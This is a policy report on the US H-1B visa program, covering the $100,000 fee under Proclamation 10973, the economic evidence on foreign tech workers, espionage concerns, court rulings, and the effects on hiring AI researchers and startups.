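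A multinational that cannot bring an engineer to the United States can employ the same person elsewhere. Glennon compared companies before and after the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. The heaviest users of the visa increased employment at their foreign subsidiaries by 27 percent more than companies that had not used the program. Most of the growth came in Canada, India and China, and research-intensive companies responded most strongly.

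Glennon's estimate of 0.3 foreign jobs per unfilled visa comes from the visa lotteries, and she considered it a lower bound, partly because it leaves out subsidiaries in countries new to the company. Even so, it implies that many of the unfilled jobs did not reappear abroad. An engineer in Vancouver may still work for an American company, but Canada gets the taxes and most of the ideas that spread to neighboring businesses. Startups have fewer ways to employ workers abroad, as Glennon explained in Osmonbekov (2026), *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas*, so losing a worker hurts them more directly.

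### Which Americans lose

Proclamation 10973, which imposed the $100,000 fee, cites a study of the 1990s technology boom, *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.* (2017). Bound, Khanna and Morales modeled the American economy with data from 1994 to 2001 and then simulated it without the immigration. In that simulation, American computer scientists' wages in 2001 were 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher, and the number of Americans working in the field was 6.1 to 10.8 percent higher.

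The proclamation mentions only those losses. In the same model, immigration raised the output of IT goods by 1.9 to 2.5 percent, lowered consumer prices, increased IT companies' profits and left Americans as a group better off. Both the losses and the gains depend on the model's assumptions, including that skilled immigrants add to innovation. Americans who leave computer science can also take other jobs, so the employment figure does not measure unemployment.

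Mahajan and colleagues found that when a company won H-1B visas, some of its workers benefited and others were hurt. Recently hired young graduates, both American and foreign, earned 4 to 5 percent more than similar workers at companies that lost. Workers without degrees gained about 3 percent. But young American graduates who had been at the company longer earned 5 percent less and were more likely to leave. They are a small part of the workforce, though they are similar to the workers whom critics say the H-1B harms.

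Anderson dismisses the fear of displacement because the number of US-born graduates in computer jobs rose by more than 1.1 million, or 62 percent, between 2003 and 2021. Demand grew quickly, but the number might have risen further with fewer immigrants. The National Academies cited more direct evidence. In cities where companies lost more H-1B applications in the lottery, computer jobs for US citizens later declined and graduates' wages grew more slowly. Doran and colleagues distrust comparisons between cities because luck in the lottery averages out over hundreds of companies, so the remaining differences probably have other causes.

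### Outsourcing staff and AI researchers

Outsourcing companies hire programmers on H-1B visas and contract them out to other businesses. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trump creates $100K entry fee for H-1B visas*, these companies have "hijacked" the visa lottery and pay the lowest wages the law allows. The institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, blames the prevailing wage levels, which are so low that most H-1B workers earn less than the local average for their occupation.

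The size of the discount is in dispute. Proclamation 10973 cites a 36 percent discount for entry-level H-1B jobs compared with regular full-time workers. Beginners earn less than experienced people in any occupation, so experience explains some of that gap. Anderson replies that H-1B workers in computer jobs earned an average of $129,000 in 2022, and that legal and government fees can add $31,800. But his average combines Google engineers with contract programmers, and Glennon noted that, judging by pay, Indian outsourcing companies hire very different workers from American multinationals.

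Doran and colleagues offer some support for the critics. In 2006, H-1B programmers and systems analysts earned salaries closer to those of computer support staff than those of software engineers. The economists also found signs that extra visas reduced payroll per employee and raised profits, but considered these results more speculative than their findings on jobs and patents.

The market for leading AI researchers looks nothing like this. Kraus noted that companies have offered them nine-figure pay packages. The Economic Policy Institute drew the same distinction when it objected that a flat $100,000 fee could still be worth paying for an employer who makes $200,000 in profit from an entry-level IT worker paid $60,000, yet deter one who pays an AI expert $300,000.

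Even Neufeld complained to Congress that the H-1B serves employers seeking workers with "middling talents and middling pay". He cited simulations in which giving visas to the best-paid applicants, instead of by lottery, raised the program's economic value by 88 percent over ten years. On that estimate, selecting by pay would add almost as much value as doubling the number of visas. But pay would be a poor guide to talent at startups that offer shares in place of salary.

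These estimates also come from a time when AI models could do little programming. Even the follow-up to the 2020 lotteries ends in 2022. If AI takes over routine coding, the case for admitting ordinary IT staff could weaken while the case for admitting researchers stays strong. These data cannot test that possibility.

### Espionage and researchers lost to rivals

The security case for restriction is that American universities attract some of the most capable students in the world, and a rival government can reward or pressure some of them to bring back what they learn. The National Academies accepted that this could be a real danger and that nobody has the tools to establish researchers' deeper motives. They cited a Strider Technologies report that identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory between 1987 and 2021 and whom China recruited to continue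 military research in China. Much of what such people take home is in their heads, and laws against theft cannot recover it.

The best-known number in this debate is much weaker evidence. The FBI has put the annual cost of Chinese counterfeiting, software piracy and theft of trade secrets at $225 billion to $600 billion. The National Academies traced the estimate to a 2017 report by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. Its largest component, trade-secret theft costing 1 to 3 percent of national output, came from a 2014 publication by PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. At 3 percent, the stolen secrets would be worth as much as everything the country spends on research and development. Another think tank put the loss from Chinese cyber espionage, which does not require a visa, at $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

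Supporters of immigration also cite doubtful numbers. Anderson's group estimated that every 1,000 doctoral students kept out of US universities cost the economy $210 billion in patents over ten years, or $210 million per student.

The National Academies concluded that the benefits of foreign students and open research "far outweigh" the risks. Their members come largely from a research community that depends on foreign students, but critics have not produced a comparable assessment. Kraus argued that AI companies could reduce espionage by vetting employees and improving cybersecurity, and that China is already too close behind to gain much by copying. His second point is less convincing, because a stolen method may matter more when rivals are nearly even.

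The government already screens by background. Since 2020, Proclamation 10043 has barred Chinese graduate students with ties to universities that support China's military, and consular officers have refused thousands of visas under it, according to Anderson. A broader ban would hurt American research. He counted 79,644 Chinese-born people with doctorates working mainly in research and development in the United States, more than from any other foreign country.

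Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022), in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American STEM doctorates from 2000 to 2015 were still in the country in early 2017. This weakens the claim that the United States mainly trains scientists for China, though the few who leave may still be important. The data also predate the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. The National Academies found that the campaign frightened researchers of Chinese origin and drove some talent out of the country.

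Green-card delays also discourage people from staying. Neufeld cited an estimate that each extra year of waiting lowers the share of new PhDs who stay by more than 5 percentage points. The Institute for Progress reported a CSET survey in which a third of the AI PhDs who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision.

Neufeld illustrates the harm from such losses with Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who trained at Caltech and MIT. He could not get a green card and went home, where he invented polar codes, a method of correcting transmission errors that Chinese companies built into 5G networks. Neufeld told Congress that the United States would lead in 5G if Arikan had stayed. That claim is too strong, since companies anywhere could have developed the same idea.

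Other governments are recruiting more actively. Britain has set up a £54 million fund to attract researchers. According to Anderson, China's Qiming program offers top scientists signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. In October 2025, China also introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. China's earlier programs mostly brought Chinese scientists home, but the five-year plan its legislature adopted in March 2026 calls for an immigration system to attract leading researchers from the rest of the world.

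## Why did policy turn to restricting the H-1B, and what has happened since?

In September 2025, President Trump put a $100,000 charge on most new H-1B workers hired from abroad. The visa already had critics in both parties and had divided Trump's own supporters.

### The quarrel over the H-1B

The division became public in December 2024, when Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born venture capitalist, as a White House adviser on AI. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, attacked Krishnan for wanting to lift the per-country limit on green cards. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had picked to lead an effort to cut government spending, replied that American companies could not find enough excellent engineers at home. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the H-1B a scam, but Trump at first sided with Musk.

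The two camps agreed on more than their insults suggested. Within days Musk called the program broken and proposed a higher minimum salary and a yearly charge to make hiring a foreigner cost more than hiring an American. The Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, then published an article titled *Elon Musk is Right about H-1Bs*. The Department of Homeland Security later cited the article in *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), the rule that favors better-paid workers in the H-1B lottery.

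From the left, Senator Bernie Sanders said in January 2025 that corporations used the visa to replace well-paid Americans with cheap foreign labor. He wanted to raise employers' fees and spend the money on scholarships for American students. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, reintroduced their H-1B bill that September. It would make employers advertise jobs to Americans first and give foreign graduates with advanced STEM degrees priority for the visas.

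Business groups and many Democrats defend the H-1B program. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the $100,000 fee prohibitive, especially for small and medium-sized companies, in its *U.S. Chamber Statement on H-1B Decision* (2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, warned the administration that China's new K visa could become a "powerful magnet" for the people the United States was discouraging, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

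According to Mullick's *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress* (2026), layoffs that employers attribute to AI have since increased opposition to the H-1B. Immigration lawyers quoted in Business Standard's *US midterm results unlikely to bring immediate H-1B visa relief* (2026) thought the November elections could lead to more congressional scrutiny of the restrictions, but not to quick relief.

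The administration kept the dispute out of its AI strategy. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, covered data centers, exports and training for American workers, but proposed nothing on visas for foreign researchers. Two months later Trump changed the terms for hiring them in Proclamation 10973, which does not mention AI.

### What Proclamation 10973 did

In the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), Trump accused employers of using the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper and less skilled workers. IT workers' share of the program had grown from 32 percent in fiscal 2003 to an average of more than 65 percent over the previous five years. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was 6.1 percent. Trump also listed companies that had cut jobs while receiving H-1B approvals. One had more than 5,000 approvals in a year when it announced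 over 15,000 layoffs. Approvals can include renewals for existing staff, and the layoffs may have been in other kinds of work, so the comparison is weaker evidence of replacement than it appears.

The 2021 commission wanted to attract foreign researchers for national security reasons, to stay ahead of China. Trump used national security to argue for restriction. He argued that abuse of the H-1B discourages Americans from careers in science and technology, and so puts American leadership in those fields at risk. The argument is serious because students do consider pay and job prospects, and a country that depends on foreign engineers can lose them to a rival or to a change in politics.

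But Trump's main evidence was the study of the 1990s technology boom, in which immigration also left Americans as a group better off. The argument also fits programmers better than AI researchers. An American student who chooses computer science because of the fee will need about a decade to finish a doctorate, while the researcher abroad could have started work immediately. Trump's other security claim was that police had investigated outsourcing companies for visa fraud and money laundering. Those investigations concern the companies more than the visa.

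The payment applied to petitions filed from September 21, 2025, for people outside the country without a valid H-1B visa. In October, USCIS confirmed that employers owed nothing when someone already in the United States changed status or extended a stay, as long as the agency approved the request. These people were not entering the country, so Trump's power over entry did not cover them. But the startup that hired the Indian machine-learning graduate would have owed $100,000 for an equally good researcher in Bangalore. Universities also had to pay for hires from abroad, although Congress had exempted them from the cap.

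Trump allowed the Homeland Security secretary to exempt a person, a company or a whole industry from the payment in the national interest, which left room for an exemption for AI research. But USCIS said that exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and would be granted only if, among other conditions, no American was available for the job and requiring the payment would significantly undermine US interests. The Congressional Research Service reported that medical associations and universities asked for exemptions anyway.

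### Is the fee a condition of entry or a tax?

The Chamber of Commerce sued over the $100,000 fee in Washington, DC, and lost on December 23, 2025. Judge Beryl Howell held that Congress had given the president broad authority over the entry of foreigners, and that the fee rested on "a straightforward reading" of the laws granting it, as quoted in Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit* (2026). She declined to judge whether the policy was wise. CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel officers, noted that she treated the agencies' role as "ministerial", meaning that they had only carried out a lawful order. The Chamber had conceded that its challenge to the agencies' procedures would fail if the proclamation was lawful.

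Twenty Democratic state attorneys general won the opposite result in Massachusetts on June 8, 2026, when Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the policy that put the proclamation into effect. He held that the agencies had imposed a tax, which only Congress can authorize, and that Congress had not authorized it. He also found that they had made a binding rule without inviting public comment, exceeded their powers under the immigration laws and acted arbitrarily.

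President Obama appointed both judges, so party loyalty does not explain the difference. Howell's reading implies that a president who can keep H-1B workers out altogether can also admit those whose employers pay. But a payment requirement raises money, which a ban does not. Congress also set several H-1B fees, and the Chamber argued on appeal that the president cannot replace those fees with his own, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

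Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court strengthened the tax argument. In February 2026 it overturned Trump's global tariffs 6–3, holding that a president needs explicit authority from Congress to raise revenue. The Chamber's lawyer told the appeals court in Washington that the H-1B fee was the same kind of measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026). Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States* reports that at a hearing on March 9, two of that court's judges seemed uneasy with the government's claim that no court could review the fee.

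Sorokin's ruling did not help employers immediately. On June 12 he partly paused it so that the government could ask the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, for a longer stay, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2026). The First Circuit denied the longer stay on July 24 (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Employers' 90-day window to file for that spring's lottery winners had already closed.

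The restriction was due to expire in September 2026, but on September 18 Trump extended it for another year (Legal 500, *Business Immigration Monthly*, 2026). The extension did not override the courts, but it would let the government charge employers again if it wins on appeal. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to coordinate their reviews of H-1B applications from employers that had laid off workers or planned to. IANS noted that existing law does not automatically bar such employers from the program.

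Around October 1, a federal judge in California also blocked the fee (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). The judge found that the agencies had ignored the required rulemaking procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). Agencies can fix a procedural fault by starting again with a formal rule, but a new rule would not give them the power to tax, so Sorokin's ruling is the greater threat to the fee. If the appeals courts in Boston and Washington disagree about the fee, the Supreme Court will probably have to decide.

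### How weighted selection treats a new AI researcher

Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to favor highly skilled and highly paid workers. The department had tried to do this in January 2021, when it finalized a rule that would have ranked registrations strictly by wage level, but a court struck it down that September. The new rule weights the lottery instead, because the department concluded that a strict ranking would have left little chance for entry-level workers, "some of whom may still be highly skilled".

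The Department of Homeland Security estimated the effect from petitions filed in fiscal 2020 through 2024:

| Wage level | Share of past petitions | Odds in the random draw | Odds in the weighted draw | Change in visas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (entry) | 28% | 29.59% | 15.29% | −10,099 |
| II (qualified) | 55% | 29.59% | 30.58% | +2,373 |
| III (experienced) | 12% | 29.59% | 45.87% | +4,496 |
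| IV (fully competent) | 5% | 29.59% | 61.16% | +3,230 |

The random draw picked about 94,900 of 320,711 people in an average year, or 29.59 percent. With the new weights, the average person has about 1.94 entries, so each entry carries a little over a 15 percent chance of selection. The department multiplied that figure by a person's number of entries to estimate their chance. It assumed that employers would not change their offers. If many of them raise salaries to reach a higher level, each entry will carry a smaller chance.

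Wage levels are set separately for each occupation and area, so a highly paid beginner can rank below a senior worker in another occupation or area who earns much less. Level IV is at about the 67th percentile of local pay for the occupation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments*.

Suppose a San Francisco startup offers a new AI PhD $160,000, and the local wage for her occupation is $140,000 at Level I and $165,000 at Level II. She is at Level I, so she gets one lottery entry. Suppose also that a Tulsa company offers an experienced accountant $95,000, and the Level IV wage for accountants there is $90,000. He gets four entries. The department's estimates give him a 61 percent chance of selection and her 15 percent, although she would earn $65,000 more. The gap narrows if she has a US doctorate and he has no advanced US degree,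 because she gets a second chance at the 20,000 places reserved for people with such degrees. Any shares the startup gives her generally do not count toward her wage level.

One argument for comparing workers this way is that a ranking by salary alone would favor expensive cities and well-paid industries. But the method rewards seniority more than scarce skill. The 88 percent gain in economic value that Neufeld cited came from simulations that chose the best-paid applicants, so it does not apply to this system. A new AI PhD would do better under the Grassley–Durbin bill, which gives priority to degrees.

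The Labor Department may soon make the startup's position harder. In March 2026 it proposed raising the Level I wage from about the 17th to the 34th percentile of comparable local wages, roughly where Level II is today. It estimated that the change would cost employers $1.46 billion in the first year, IANS reported. The proposal reached the White House budget office for review in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026). In the example, the startup would have to pay the researcher about $165,000 to sponsor her at all, and she would still have only one lottery entry.

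### A second fee, aimed at different people

On August 25, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a $103,265 fee for each cap-subject H-1B petition. The amount is close to Trump's $100,000 fee, but many of the employers who would pay it are different.

| | Payment under Proclamation 10973 | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's power over entry | The department's power to recover the cost of immigration services |
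| Companies hiring graduates already in the country | Mostly exempt | Must pay |
| Universities hiring from abroad | Must pay | Exempt |
| Status in early December 2026 | Blocked by courts; restriction extended to September 2027 | Proposed, not final |

The department calculated the fee by dividing $8.78 billion in costs at six agencies by 85,000 petitions. Those costs include immigration courts, border inspections and visa processing abroad. USCIS's main fee account, which holds most of the fees that applicants of all kinds pay, provided $7.0 billion in fiscal 2025, less than the new fee alone would raise. The department considered spreading the cost among all applicants but decided that many of them were less able to pay than H-1B employers. It also said that employers subject to both charges would owe both, so if the government wins its appeal and finalizes the new fee, a startup that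 recruits one engineer from abroad under the cap could owe $203,265.

According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Institute for Progress objected that the law lets the department charge for deciding immigration cases, not for the much wider range of work it wants to fund. The institute also expected the fee to leave some of the 85,000 places empty. The revenue would then fall short, because the department needs all 85,000 payments to cover the costs. With half as many petitions, the department would collect about $4.4 billion.

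A fee on Optional Practical Training (OPT) would affect graduates even earlier. In August 2026 the department sent the White House a draft rule on OPT fees, and Forum Together cited reports of a fee of about $100,000. The department has not published the text. The same month, it also limited Curricular Practical Training, which lets students do internships before they graduate, to work that a degree program requires of every student. Universities including Harvard and MIT paused some approvals.

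These proposals would apply to the graduates whom the proclamation did not cover. The AI startup in the example could avoid the 2025 payment by hiring a graduate of an American university. If both new fees took effect, it might have to pay about $100,000 to employ her for up to three years and another $103,265 to keep her on an H-1B.

### What has changed so far

The largest measured effect was on universities and other cap-exempt employers. In the fee's first eight months, their new petitions for workers who would get their visas abroad fell by 91 percent, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarized by IANS. Forum Together applies the 91 percent figure to all H-1B petitions received by consulates, which is too broad.

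Trump complained about IT outsourcing companies, but the drop in petitions came among employers that recruit many PhDs from abroad. The fee may not explain all of the drop. In January 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies and public universities from sponsoring H-1B workers without written permission from the state, and the Trump administration also barred travelers from dozens of countries. Some researchers may have come on O-1 or J-1 visas instead, so American research has probably lost fewer people than the fall in petitions suggests.

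Companies still filled all 85,000 capped places for fiscal 2027, which Forum Together takes as proof that employers continue to need the program. The filled cap also suggests that the fee changed who got the visas more than how many were issued, since employers could avoid it by hiring someone already in the country. AI companies could therefore hire most of the PhDs in the lottery without paying the fee, but hiring a specialist from a foreign laboratory became much more expensive.

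The fee has not driven out all the large outsourcing companies. *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that USCIS approved 2,088 H-1B workers for new employment at Infosys, an Indian IT company, in fiscal 2026, up from 257 the year before. The number had been 2,489 in fiscal 2024, so much of the rise was a recovery from one low year. One company's total is also weak evidence about the outsourcing industry as a whole.

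Startups are harder to track because the approval figures leave out companies that decided not to file. A large company can absorb a $100,000 payment, but a startup that needs one particular researcher may have to give up the hire.
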